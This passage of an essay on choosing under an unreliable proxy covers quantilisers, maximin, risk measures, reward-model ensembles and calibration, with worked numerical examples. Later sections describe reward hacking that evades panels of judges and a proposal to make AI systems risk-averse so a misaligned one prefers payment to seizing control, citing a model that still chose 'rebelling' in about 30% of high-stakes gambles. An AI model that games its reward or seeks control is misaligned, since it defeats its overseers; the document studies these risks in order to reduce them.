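Taylor started from a slightly different assumption, that the *absolute* error |U − V| averages at most k under D. This lets the proxy underrate some options, but the answer is the same. If V exceeds U somewhere, lowering it to U there reduces the average absolute error, so the new V still meets the limit, and the change does not raise any lottery's expected V. The adversary therefore never uses hidden gains. Hidden gains also cannot cancel hidden costs in an average of absolute errors. In the earlier factory example, the average error is 0 but the average absolute error is 10, so the decision-maker would have known that the proxy was unreliable.

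With the hundred plans and k = 0.1, the best q is 0.45. The top 45 plans score 0.78 on average, and subtracting 0.1/0.45 leaves a guarantee of 0.558.

Taylor also allows for not acting. Let α be the probability of acting, and suppose that doing nothing is worth 0. The guarantee becomes α times the best quantiliser's guarantee. This is largest at α = 1 if that guarantee is positive and at α = 0 if it is negative, so an intermediate probability never helps. For the hundred plans, the guarantee stays positive until k reaches 0.505, the average score under D. Above that, she should do nothing. This assumes that doing nothing is harmless, which is plausible for an investor who can leave money in the bank but not for a hospital with patients waiting.

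### Why randomising helps

A person who maximises expected utility never gains by choosing at random among options. A lottery's expected value is a weighted average of the values of its options, and Savage points out that such an average can't exceed the largest of those values.

Randomising can raise a guarantee because options can fail in different states. With the hundred plans, the worst case for any single plan is its score minus 10, so the best guarantee from choosing one is −9. But under k, only one plan can have a hidden loss of 10, so a lottery spread evenly over 45 plans has at most a 1 in 45 chance of incurring it. In the table of three options, randomising doesn't raise the maximin guarantee, because no option is worth more than 3 when the proxy is wrong.

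Another of Savage's examples involves three coins, either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny. A player must guess which kind is the odd one out, and loses 8 for a wrong guess and 1 for inspecting a coin. Guessing by the toss of a fair coin gives an expected loss of 4. Always inspecting the first coin doesn't help, because it may be the odd one, and the lowest worst-case expected loss is then 5, from tossing for the answer anyway. If the player instead inspects a coin chosen at random and guesses the opposite kind, the guess is wrong one time in three. The expected loss is 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67, whichever kind is odd. Savage explains statisticians' preference for random samples in the same way.

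Wald proved that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax rule is also the best rule for someone with a particular prior, which he called *least favourable*. Under this prior for the hundred plans, exactly one plan hides a loss of 10. A plan with a score s above 0.558 is the bad one with probability (s − 0.558)/10, and the other plans are never bad. The top plan therefore has a 4.4% chance of being bad, and the plan scoring 0.56 has a 0.02% chance. Each of the top 45 plans is worth 0.558 on average, and every other plan is worth less, so no lottery can guarantee more than the 0.558 that the quantiliser guarantees.

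Someone who held that prior could take the top plan and expect 0.558 without randomising. The lottery is useful to a decision-maker who doesn't hold that prior, because the lottery's guarantee doesn't depend on which plan is bad.

Wald showed that, under general conditions, for any decision rule, some rule that is optimal for a prior, or a limit of such rules, does at least as well in every state. Bayesians sometimes argue from theorems like this that rules without probabilities are unnecessary. But the decision-maker need not believe that prior. The prior above was calculated from U and k, and nobody would have arrived at it by thinking about the plans.

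Randomising protects her only if she accepts the draw. If the quantiliser draws plan ninety, whose worst case is 0.90 − 10 = −9.1, and she applies maximin again, she will want to keep redrawing. She has to judge the lottery as a whole and commit to it in advance. Savage saw the same weakness in agreements like Peter and Paul's, because one of them will probably want to back out after seeing the sample. Randomising also fails against a real opponent who can see the draw before choosing where to do harm.

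A rule that slightly improves the guarantee can also give a much worse result in one state. In the table, the lottery that minimises the greatest regret takes A one time in 32 and B otherwise. Its greatest regret is 3.875, compared with 4 for B alone. But if the proxy is wrong, the lottery is worth −0.875 on average, while B is worth 2. Compared with B, the lottery gains an eighth of a unit if the proxy is right and loses almost 3 units if it is wrong.

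### Too much caution

Savage considered maximin on utilities untenable, and his main example is a ladder that might be defective. Throwing it away and buying another has utility −1, while using it has utility 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective. Maximin requires replacing the ladder, even after a free test, if the test has any chance of passing a defective ladder, because relying on the test would make the worst-case expected utility slightly lower than −1.

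The same happens with a proxy. Suppose a free audit always passes a proxy that is right and catches 99% of those that are wrong. A sensible plan is to take A if the proxy passes and C if it fails. This plan is worth 10 if the proxy is right and 0.99 × 3 − 0.01 × 90 = 2.07 if it is wrong. Maximin still selects C, which gives up 7 units if the proxy is right to avoid losing 0.93 if it is wrong. Minimax regret selects the audit plan, because its greatest regret is 0.93.

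Minimax regret can also ignore evidence. Savage imagines someone in the 1950s being offered an even-money bet that the internal combustion engine will be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Under the rule, the person tosses a coin to decide whether to accept, although almost anyone would have thought it a bad bet. In the preface to the second edition, Savage listed minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

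A defender of maxmin expected utility can reply that the excess comes from taking every state seriously, and that a narrower set of priors removes it. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* separates preferences that depend on caution from those that don't. It calls choosing one option over another objectively rational if the first does at least as well under every prior in the set, and subjectively rational if the first has at least as high a minimum expected utility. When p is at most 20%, B beats C under every prior, so preferring B to C doesn't depend on caution. B beats A under only some of the priors, and a less cautious person with the same information could reasonably choose A.

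TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) describes Leonid Hurwicz's rule, which scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. The weight on the best case is called the coefficient of optimism. The rule picks C if the coefficient is below 0.25, A if it is above about 0.96, and B in between. For these options, the coefficient works exactly like a probability that the proxy is right, so a user who can defend a value for it may not need a worst-case rule.

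### Dependence on the set

How cautious maximin is depends almost entirely on the set of states. With the same proxy, changing only the decision-maker's beliefs about its error can produce both the boldest and the most cautious behaviour in this comparison. If every error is at most e, the worst case for each option is its proxy score U minus e, so maximin chooses the option with the highest score. If the absolute error averages at most k, maximin is a quantiliser. If only the signed error averages at most k, and gains and losses are both unbounded, Carey's theorems imply that maximin is imitation.

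A barely credible state inside the set can also determine the choice, while a slightly less credible one outside it has no effect. In the table, removing the state where the proxy is wrong changes the choice from C to A. The usual reply is that specifying a set makes the user's assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them. That seems right, but it helps only if she can give reasons for the boundary. A record of total losses can be a reason for choosing k, but an attractive answer is not a reason for choosing a radius.

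Shrinking 𝒱 can make a quantiliser less cautious. In discussion of Taylor's proposal, a commenter suggested limiting the adversary to cost functions that a practical learning system could represent, and training the adversary and the lottery together. Such an adversary might be unable to single out one plan among many similar ones, which would permit stronger selection. However, the guarantee would fail for any real cost outside the smaller class.

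### Irrelevant options

Adding an option that nobody would choose can change which option minimax regret picks. Suppose a fourth option, E, is worth −20 if the proxy is right and 10 if it is wrong. The best result in the second state rises from 3 to 10, so B's greatest regret rises from 4 to 8, while C's stays at 7 and E's is 30. Minimax regret now picks C instead of B, although B and C are worth the same as before. Lotteries do not remove the problem. Without E, the best lottery picks B about 97% of the time, and with E it picks C every time.

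Savage credits this objection to Herman Chernoff and compares someone who follows the rule to a customer who learns that the butcher has geese and therefore buys a duck instead of a chicken. He concedes that a rule with this property cannot be said to find the *best* option, but defends it as a rule of thumb for cases where the user's probabilities are too vague to determine which option is best. He also thinks the pattern is natural in a committee. Members who were about to agree on chicken might well compromise on duck once some of them learn that they could have had goose.

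The reply works less well for a single decision-maker choosing by a proxy. Anyone who can add options to her list can steer her choice without improving anything. A search that generates thousands of candidate plans will also add many that do very well in one unlikely state and badly elsewhere. Maximin avoids this problem because each option's worst case stays the same when the list grows. The quantiliser's 𝒱 refers to the whole of D, so adding plans to D can change its choice, but a plan with very little probability under D has very little effect.

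Savage also objects that using regret in groups ignores how many people hold each opinion, so one dissenter counts as much as a hundred. Members could also misreport their beliefs to influence the result.

### The dispute over info-gap

Moshe Sniedovich, the most persistent critic of info-gap, makes two charges. One is that info-gap is a form of maximin, which Ben-Haim had denied. The hundred plans support Sniedovich here. Suppose the decision-maker doesn't know k but needs an expected true utility of at least 0.405. A quantiliser achieves this as long as

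k ≤ q × (E_Q[U] − 0.405).

The right-hand side is largest at q = 0.6, where she can tolerate a mean hidden cost of 0.18. With imitation, she can tolerate only 0.1. Maximin with k = 0.18 also picks q = 0.6, and guarantees exactly 0.405. The two rules select the same set of lotteries as the target and the limit vary, but the user of one starts with a target and the user of the other starts with a limit on the error.

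Ben-Haim answers that the starting point matters. Uncertainty often has no known limit, and when it doesn't, a worst case over everything would be infinitely bad, but a user who can name a target can still compare options. This is a fair defence of info-gap as a practical method, even if the mathematics is the same.

Sniedovich's other, more damaging objection is that info-gap measures robustness outwards from an estimate, even though people use it because they expect that estimate to be poor. Suppose one option meets the target until the error reaches 10 and is ruinous beyond that, while another falls slightly short once the error reaches 8 but never gets worse. Info-gap ranks the first option higher. Sniedovich calls this "voodoo decision theory" and recommends methods that examine the whole range of possibilities.

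Defenders reply that the estimate is still the best one available, and that it is useful to know how far it can err before the plan fails. This argument is reasonable when large errors are much rarer than small ones. It is weaker for options that ranked first under a proxy, because the optimiser's curse makes large errors more likely among them. The quantiliser version avoids some of this difficulty because it measures error from zero, averaged over D, and does not rely on an estimate for the winning plan.

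## Risk-averse rules

Risk-averse rules give bad outcomes extra weight but still account for how likely they are. A decision-maker who can assign a probability to the proxy being wrong may prefer them to maximin, which picks C from the last section's three options however small that probability is. In the examples below, A, B and C are again worth 10, 6 and 3 if the proxy is right, and −90, 2 and 3 if it is wrong.

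### Ways of measuring risk

Economists usually model risk aversion with a *concave* utility function, u, under which each extra unit of value adds less than the one before. The decision-maker maximises the average of u(V) instead of the average of V, so she prefers a sure 3 to a gamble that averages 3. A convenient choice is *exponential utility*,

u(v) = −exp(−av),

where a higher coefficient, a, means more risk aversion. The result is easier to read as a *certainty equivalent*, the sure value that she would like exactly as much as the gamble:

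−(1/a) × log E[exp(−aV)].

Suppose the proxy has a 1% chance of being wrong. Expected value picks A, which averages 9 against 5.96 for B. Exponential utility with a coefficient of 0.1 picks B, whose certainty equivalent is 5.95. A's is −44 because the rare loss enters the calculation as exp(9), about 8,100, and outweighs everything else. This rule would pick A only if the chance of error were below about one in 45,000. The coefficient depends on the units, so measuring value in units a tenth of the size would require a coefficient of 0.01 to express the same preferences.

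*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average of a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst fifth. Now suppose the proxy has a 5% chance of being wrong. The worst fifth of A's outcomes consists of the 5% at −90 and another 15% at 10, which average −15.

| Measure | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 5 | 5.8 | 3 | B |
| CVaR at 20% | −15 | 5 | 3 | B |
| CVaR at 5% | −90 | 2 | 3 | C |
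| 5% quantile | −90 | 2 | 3 | C |
| Median | 10 | 6 | 3 | A |

CVaR at 100% is the expected value, and as the fraction shrinks it approaches maximin. Rockafellar (2018), in *Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis*, gives a formula for losses that becomes, for gains,

CVaR at s = the maximum over t of t − E[max(0, t − V)]/s.

For A at 20%, the best t is 10, and the formula gives 10 − 5/0.2 = −15. A computer can therefore find the CVaR without first identifying the worst outcomes.

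The last two rows of the table show *quantile maximisation*, which is a different rule from quantilising despite the similar name. A quantile maximiser picks the option with the highest value at a fixed quantile of its outcomes, such as the median, rather than drawing an option at random. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, derives the rule from conditions on preferences, with maximin as the special case of the lowest quantile. The rule uses only the order of the outcomes, so it works for ranked outcomes such as school grades, and a few extreme outcomes can't distort it.

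That last property is a drawback when the danger is an extreme outcome. With a 5% chance of error, maximising any quantile up to 5% selects C and maximising any higher quantile selects A, so B is never chosen. A median maximiser would still choose A if the loss were a million instead of 90. Rostek advises against the rule where the spread of outcomes matters.

Banks call the same quantity *value at risk*, and it can make diversification look risky. Suppose each of two independent loans has a 4% chance of losing 100. At the 5% level, the value at risk is 0 for each loan but 100 for the pair, because the pair has a 7.8% chance of losing at least 100. The CVaR is 80 for each loan and about 103 for the pair, which is less than the sum of the two loans' CVaRs.

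### Why the hidden cost stays hidden

Each of these rules needs a distribution of outcomes for every option. If the decision-maker scores those outcomes with the proxy, the rule ignores any harm the proxy misses. In the example of the hundred plans, each plan has one certain score. An increasing function u doesn't change the ranking of the scores, and the CVaR of a certain score is the score itself. Every risk-averse rule therefore takes the top plan and gets −9, just as the maximiser does. The decision-maker wouldn't randomise either, because no lottery over the plans scores as well as a sure 1.00.

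Risk aversion about the score can increase the harm from an unreliable proxy. Suppose one project has a certain score of 1.0 because the proxy omits its main danger. A second project, scored accurately, will be worth 0 or 2.2 with equal probability. Maximizing expected value selects the second project, which averages 1.1. Exponential utility with a coefficient of 1 gives the second project a certainty equivalent of 0.59, so it selects the project with the hidden danger. Omitting a danger from the proxy also makes an option look more predictable, and a risk-averse rule favors predictable options.

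### Risk aversion over several utility functions

The rule protects her against proxy error only if it covers different possibilities for V itself. The table of A, B and C does this, since its two states are two candidate utility functions. She values each option under every candidate, weights the candidates by their probabilities, and applies a risk-averse measure to the results. A plain average would not make her cautious, because using it amounts to maximising a single utility function, the average of the candidates.

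Even this may not help, as the example of the hundred plans shows. Suppose she believes that exactly one plan has a hidden loss of 10 and that each plan is equally likely to have it, which gives a hundred candidates. Every plan then has a 1% chance of being 10 worse than its score. The top-scoring plan therefore offers better values than the others at the same odds, so any risk-averse rule will still pick it.

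The answer changes if she judges lotteries instead. For each candidate, she first calculates a lottery's average true utility, then applies CVaR to those hundred averages. The top plan averages −9 under one candidate and 1 under the rest. A random draw from the top 45 plans averages 0.558 under 45 of the candidates and 0.78 under the others. CVaR at 22% or below selects the 45-plan lottery, the same quantiliser that maximin selected in the last section. At 23% it selects the top plan alone. So risk aversion can reproduce a quantiliser, but only if she averages over her own random draw before measuring the risk, and a very small change in the chosen fraction can remove the protection.

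### An adversary with limited power

CVaR and exponential utility are also worst-case rules. Let P₀ be the probabilities that the decision-maker gives to the states, and imagine an adversary who can replace them with another distribution, P. Then

CVaR at s = the minimum of E_P[V] over every P whose density ratio to P₀ never exceeds 1/s.

The adversary does the most harm by giving as much probability as it can to the worst outcome, then to the next worst, and so on, just as a quantiliser fills from the top. The outcomes it covers are exactly the worst fraction s. A has a 5% chance of error, so with s = 20% the adversary can multiply that chance by five, to 25%, which makes A worth 10 − 25 = −15. CVaR is therefore maxmin expected utility with a particular set of priors, and s determines the size of the set.

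Exponential utility puts no cap on the adversary but charges for distance:

−(1/a) × log E[exp(−aV)] = the minimum over P of E_P[V] + KL(P‖P₀)/a.

In the earlier case of a 1% chance of error and a = 0.1, the adversary raises that chance to 99.6%, which lowers A's average to −89.6. The KL divergence is 4.56 nats, so the KL penalty adds back 45.6, and the total is the certainty equivalent of −44. The penalty does little to deter an adversary when one outcome is bad enough, for the same reason that it does little to limit a tilt when one score is high enough.

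The quantiliser and the exponential tilt solve these same two problems with the roles reversed. The decision-maker does the reweighting, and she reweights D.

| Who reweights | Density ratio capped | KL charged |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary, over states, to lower V | CVaR | Exponential utility |
| The decision-maker, over options, to raise U | Quantiliser | Exponential tilt |

A quantiliser's expected score is thus the upper-tail CVaR of U under D, which averages the best fraction q instead of the worst. With the hundred plans and q = 0.5, this is again 0.755. A quantiliser maximises the expected score within its cap, and only the cap provides protection.

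The same reasoning improves the bound on hidden cost. No lottery with a density ratio of at most 1/q can have an expected hidden cost above the average of the worst fraction q of hidden costs under D. If no cost is negative, that average is at most k/q, so the new bound is never looser than the old one. When every plan has a hidden cost of 0.1 and q is 0.5, the new bound is 0.1 and the old one is 0.2. The new bound also holds when some costs are negative, and it correctly gives 10 in the factory example, where costs and gains of 10 cancelled out. But she needs to know how the worst costs are distributed, which is harder to learn than the mean hidden cost.

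Rockafellar shows that every measure of risk satisfying a few conditions has a worst-case form like these. One condition is that an option must never count as riskier than another if it is at least as good in every state. Subtracting the variance from the mean, a popular practice, violates this condition. An option worth 4 or 20 with equal probability has a mean of 12 and a variance of 64, so it scores −52, while an option that is always worth 3 scores 3.

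### Inferring the candidates from the proxy

How well a rule over several utility functions works depends on which candidates are on the list. One way to produce the list is to ask what the designer of the proxy could have meant. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) treats the proxy as evidence about the designer's goals in the settings she had in mind. In the paper's example, the designer of a robot that has to reach a target considers grass and dirt, prefers the robot to stay off the grass, and forgets about lava. A robot that optimizes her reward function as written may drive through the lava.

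The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the time spent on each kind of ground. Let φ be the average features of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment. The probability of a candidate set of weights, w, is then proportional to

P(w) × exp(β w·φ)/Z(w),

where P(w) is a prior, β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions, and Z(w) corrects for candidates that reward all behaviour highly. There was no lava in training, so every weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour there, and the evidence leaves that weight completely uncertain. The robot samples candidates from this distribution and plans a route whose worst case among them is best. It avoids the lava because some of the candidates penalise lava heavily.

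Adding a constant to a candidate utility function doesn't change which option it ranks highest, but it can change which option a risk-averse rule selects. Suppose we add 100 to all three options in the state where the proxy is wrong, so that A is worth 10 there, B 102 and C 103. Expected value still selects B when the chance of error is 5%, but CVaR at 5% and maximin now select A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the candidates need a common reference point. Of the three they tried, the best was the average behaviour from training, which every candidate then scores as 0. This makes the robot fall back on familiar behaviour when it is uncertain, so the method again relies on a trusted way of acting. Minimax regret avoids the problem by using the best option in each state as its reference.

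In the experiments, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. Robots that inferred their goals entered the lava much less often than robots that took their stated goals literally, even when no feature identified lava directly. Taking the worst candidate separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole route, because a single candidate then had to assign a low value to only one kind of ground. The method was much less successful when the robot first had to sort the ground into known types, since it sometimes classified lava as the target.

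Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same caution would make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They also warn that the inference can't work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward. A later paper, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), describes the planning step as preferring actions whose reward varies little between the candidates. This preference may have the same fault as the variance penalty above.

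### Panels of reward models

Developers of language models can also get several candidate utility functions by training several reward models. They can then score each answer by the reward models' average score, their lowest score, or their average score minus a penalty for disagreement among them. The last two rules are risk-averse.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares these rules, using a separate "gold" reward model to stand in for true utility. A panel of reward models almost always did better than a single model. When best-of-n chose among as many as 12,500 answers, neither risk-averse rule caused over-selection, in which selection is so strong that true utility falls. The plain average caused it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, the risk-averse rules reduced over-selection, but eliminating it also required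 a small KL penalty.

A panel of reward models protects against reward hacking to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Eisenstein et al. (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that panels worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even the better panels did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members shared some errors.

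Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this with a standard formula. If J judges have errors of variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J.

The panel is therefore worth J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models that judged the same items, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even a much larger panel would be worth no more than about 2.6 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one item.

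A rule that penalises disagreement among judges does not penalise an error they all share, because the judges still agree. Afrin and Shihab prove that it is impossible to detect a shared error from the judges' scores. If an amount h is added to an answer's true quality and subtracted from every judge's error, the scores stay the same, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the two cases. Risk aversion over the panel therefore misses an error the judges share, just as risk aversion about a single score misses an error in that score.

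In their own test, five judges picked from 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems. The results suggest that the choice of rule may matter little.

| Rule | Problems with a correct pick |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
| Average of the panel | 10.0% |
| Lowest score | 10.8% |
| Average minus a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |

The average and the two risk-averse rules differ by a single problem. Only 3% of the model's attempts were right, so there were few correct answers to find. Learning the size of the shared error requires outside evidence of true quality. Afrin and Shihab derive a bound that uses such evidence, but 80 problems were too few to make it informative, and they estimate that about 100,000 pairs of answers would be needed.

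### Learning the weights from true evaluations

A different way to use a panel is to spend a limited number of true evaluations on finding out which members to trust. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine several models by the weighted sum

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ,

where each sᵢ is a reward model's score or the logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to an answer. SLOP stands for *sharpened logarithmic opinion pool*. It picks each answer with probability proportional to the exponential of this sum. With one language model at a weight of 1 and one reward model, SLOP is the exponential tilt. The method adjusts the weights to maximise average true utility on a calibration set, so it is not risk-averse, and it deals with an unreliable member by giving it less weight.

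In one experiment, Wang and colleagues took a model that answers questions about pictures, which was 63.4% accurate on its own, and paired it with artificial reward models of varying accuracy. They set the weights using 200 calibration questions. The reward model's weight fell as its accuracy fell. Below about 40% accuracy, roughly what guessing achieves, the weight became negative, because such a reward model helps identify wrong answers. A rule that did not allow negative weights gave the reward model zero weight at that point.

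In another experiment, one of four language models wrote up to 200 attempts at each school mathematics problem, and all four models scored each attempt. The weights for combining the scores again came from 200 problems with known answers. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers when SLOP picked the attempt with the highest weighted score.

| Model writing the attempts | One attempt | Equal weights | Best version of best-of-n | SLOP |
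|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 43.7 | 55.5 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2 | 44.1 | 56.0 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3 | 63.6 | 71.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5 | 81.5 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

The gains over best-of-n are modest, and they disappear when the strongest model, Phi-3.5, generates the answers. For the two weakest models, calibration gave Phi-3.5 most of the weight, so much of the improvement came from using a strong model to choose among a weak model's answers.

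Calibration doesn't remove the problem of shared errors. In a simplified model with two possible answers, Wang and colleagues obtain the same correlation formula as for the judges. If one member would be right 84% of the time, nine independent members would be right 99.9% of the time, but nine members with a correlation of 0.39 would be right only 93% of the time. Calibration also needs true evaluations that show the harm. Two hundred mathematics problems with known answers meet that condition, but an audit of twenty of the hundred plans would usually miss the bad one and so provide no evidence of the harm for setting the weights.

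### Prediction sets

*Conformal prediction* turns evidence about a predictor's past errors into a list of states to guard against. It uses the predictor's record on labelled cases to produce, for each new case, a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It doesn't assume that the predictor is accurate. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) ask how to act on such a set.

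Risk-Averse Calibration is an algorithm for a decision-maker who wants a guaranteed level of utility with probability at least 1 − α, and who wants that level to be as high as possible on average. It uses data to build sets of possible outcomes that contain the true outcome with that probability. If she knows only that the sets have this property, her best rule is maximin, which chooses the action with the highest worst-case utility over the set. When the sets are well designed, this rule is provably as good as any other policy. The right sets depend on what is at stake. A doctor's set can leave out a likely illness if the treatment she would choose also works for it, but leaving out a dangerous one might change the treatment. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendations, the algorithm achieved higher utility than earlier methods at the same level of safety.

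This gives a principled way to choose the set of states for maximin, a choice that was hard to justify in the last section. But the objective is a quantile, so it ignores how bad the excluded states are. If the proxy has a 5% chance of being wrong and α = 10%, the set can leave out the state in which it is wrong. The decision-maker then takes A. Her guarantee of 10 holds 95% of the time, and she loses 90 otherwise. At α = 2%, the set has to include both states, and she takes C. The coverage is also an average over all cases like those in the record. It may be much lower when the proxy gives some option an unusually high score, and selection does the most harm in those cases.

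### Risk-averse AI systems

In all the methods so far, the decision-maker is cautious about her own proxy. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) instead proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse, in case they have the wrong goals. The systems would have approximately exponential utility over resources such as money and computing power, so that one with bad goals would prefer a modest, reliable payment to a risky attempt to seize control.

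In the proposal's main example, an AI system's utility from w dollars is 1 − exp(−0.01w). The system thinks a rebellion would have a 50% chance of winning it enormous wealth and would otherwise leave it with nothing. Its utility can't exceed 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches $394. A system that valued resources in proportion to their amount would want more than half of everything it could win. Replacing the coefficient 0.01 with 0.000001 raises the necessary payment to about $3.9 million, but it also makes the system nearly risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000, so it could still do ordinary work.

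No payment is enough if the system thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. Forethought accepts this limit and expects the approach to be useful for systems that come before the most powerful ones. Too much risk aversion can also lead the system to steal. Suppose it could steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of cooperating for the $394. It cooperates if its coefficient of risk aversion is 0.01 but steals if the coefficient is 0.1. Risk aversion discourages only harms that are risky for the system itself, and it doesn't change the system's goals.

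In a reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, one of the proposal's writers called quantilisers similar in spirit to the proposal. He noted that this kind of risk aversion is compatible with maximising expected utility, and thought that training a quantiliser was still an open problem.

How to train a risk-averse system is not settled either. In practice, developers can train only on small gambles, but the important choices have enormous stakes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tests whether risk aversion learned on small gambles extends to much larger ones in Qwen3-8B, a small language model. Before training, the model chose the safe option in about 2% of the gambles with astronomical stakes. After training on gambles worth at most $100, the best methods raised this to about 70%, so the model still chose the risky option, rebelling, in about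 30% of them.

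## Deciding how strongly to select

Each rule described so far has a parameter that sets how strongly it selects, such as q for a quantiliser, n for best-of-n and b for the exponential tilt. If the decision-maker can justify a value for k, she can calculate the q with the best guarantee. If she can measure true utility for some options, she can instead increase the strength of selection until true utility stops rising.

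### The best fraction for a known k

Suppose the proxy only overrates, so a quantiliser guarantees E_Q[U] − k/q. She starts with the top-scoring option and adds the others one at a time, in descending order of score. Let g be the guarantee for the options she has so far, and q their total probability under D. An option with score s and probability d changes the guarantee to

(q × g + d × s)/(q + d),

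because it adds d × s to the total score and leaves k as it was. The new guarantee is a weighted average of g and s, so adding the option helps exactly when s is above g. She goes down the ranking until the next score is no higher than the guarantee she already has.

With the hundred plans and k = 0.1, the top 44 plans guarantee 0.5577. The next plan scores 0.56, so she adds it and the guarantee rises to 0.5578. The one after that scores 0.55, so she stops at 45 plans, which is also the maximin answer.

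When scores are continuous, the guarantee at the best q equals the threshold, t. Setting E_Q[U] − k/q equal to t and multiplying by q gives

q × (E_Q[U] − t) = k.

The left-hand side is the selected options' total excess over the threshold, weighted by D. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the threshold is 1 − q and the selected options exceed it by q/2 on average, so q²/2 = k and

q = √(2k), with a guarantee of 1 − √(2k).

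For k = 0.005, the best q is 0.1. The average score is then 0.95 and the hidden cost is at most 0.05, so the guarantee is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

The best q is 1 when k is at least the average score under D minus the lowest score. For the hundred plans, this requires a k of at least 0.495, and imitation then guarantees almost nothing. If scores were uniform between 0.9 and 1, a k of 0.05 would be enough, and imitation would still guarantee 0.90. So the best q depends on how large k is compared with the spread of the scores.

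The same condition covers a proxy that is worse than useless, such as one where true utility falls steadily as the score rises. The hidden cost must then rise faster than the score, so every option's hidden cost is at least its score minus the lowest score. Averaging over D shows that k is large enough to make q = 1 the best choice, so a decision-maker with a correct k won't select by such a proxy at all.

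### When k is wrong

The table shows what happens with uniform scores if the correct k is 0.005 but she believes something else.

| k she believes | q she chooses | Guarantee she expects | Guarantee she has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 0.003 | 0.997 | −0.58 |
| 0.0005 | 0.03 | 0.968 | 0.826 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.684 | 0.826 |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0 or less | 0.495 |

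Small errors hardly matter, since any q between 0.05 and 0.2 guarantees at least 0.875. A tenfold error in k lowers the guarantee by 0.074 in either direction. Larger errors are much worse when k is too low, because the loss can then be of any size, while a k that is too high leads at worst to imitation.

With the hundred plans, underestimating k by a factor of ten already leaves her with a lower guarantee than overestimating it by the same factor. If k is 0.1 but she believes it is 0.01, she draws from the top 14 plans and expects at least 0.86, but her actual guarantee is only 0.22. If she believes k is 1 and has to act anyway, she imitates and has a guarantee of 0.405. It therefore seems sensible to round k up when in doubt.

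### Drawing the sample

Picking at random from the best m of n draws caps the density ratio at n/m, and drawing more options at the same ratio raises the average score. With uniform scores, that average is 1 − (m + 1)/(2(n + 1)). The best of 10 averages 0.909, a random pick from the top 10 of 100 averages 0.946, and one from the top 100 of 1,000 averages 0.9496. The exact quantiliser averages 0.950, so 100 draws are enough for most of the improvement.

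She could also use the draws to choose m, by going down their ranking until the next score is no higher than the estimated guarantee, but m and the cap would then vary from one set of draws to another. It is cleaner to set the threshold with one batch and then draw fresh options until one passes, which takes about 1/q draws, where q is the fraction of options that pass. The standard error of her estimate of q is about a tenth of q if 100 of the first 1,000 options pass, and nearly a third of q if only ten do.

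She should not run the procedure several times and keep the highest-scoring result. With five runs, the cap on the density ratio rises from 1/q to 5/q, so she would select far more strongly than she had decided to.

### When the harm is at the very top

The calculation from k allows for hidden costs anywhere in the ranking, but skipping the highest-scoring options can help if the costs are concentrated there. For example, if scores are uniform and k is 0.005, the whole hidden cost could fall on the top 1% of options, which would lose 0.5 each.

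| Draws from | Average score | True utility | Guarantee from k alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.995 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Top 10% | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| The 10% just below the top 1% | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.890 |
| Only the 98.9th percentile | 0.989 | 0.989 | none |

A quantiliser that selects too strictly draws only harmful options here, and one that selects too loosely draws many mediocre ones. Dropping the top 1% and extending the range downwards, so that it still covers a tenth of D, lowers the guarantee by only 0.01 and gains 0.04 if the harm is where she suspects. The change seems worthwhile for anyone who distrusts the extreme scores.

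Always taking the option at the 98.9th percentile does better still. Someone who knew the average hidden harm at every score would have no reason to randomise and would choose the score where U minus that average is highest. But this needs very accurate knowledge. If the same total harm is spread over the top 1.2% of options instead of the top 1%, the option at the 98.9th percentile is worth 0.57, while the range below the top 1% still averages 0.93.

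Another variant picks at random among options whose scores are within, say, 10% of the highest score. With the hundred plans, eleven qualify, so the variant is close to a quantiliser with q = 0.1. But if a fault raises the top plan's score from 1 to 11, as in an earlier example, the cut-off becomes 9.9 and only that plan qualifies. The variant makes sense mainly when the score is capped and many ordinary options can reach the cap.

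### An objection about bits

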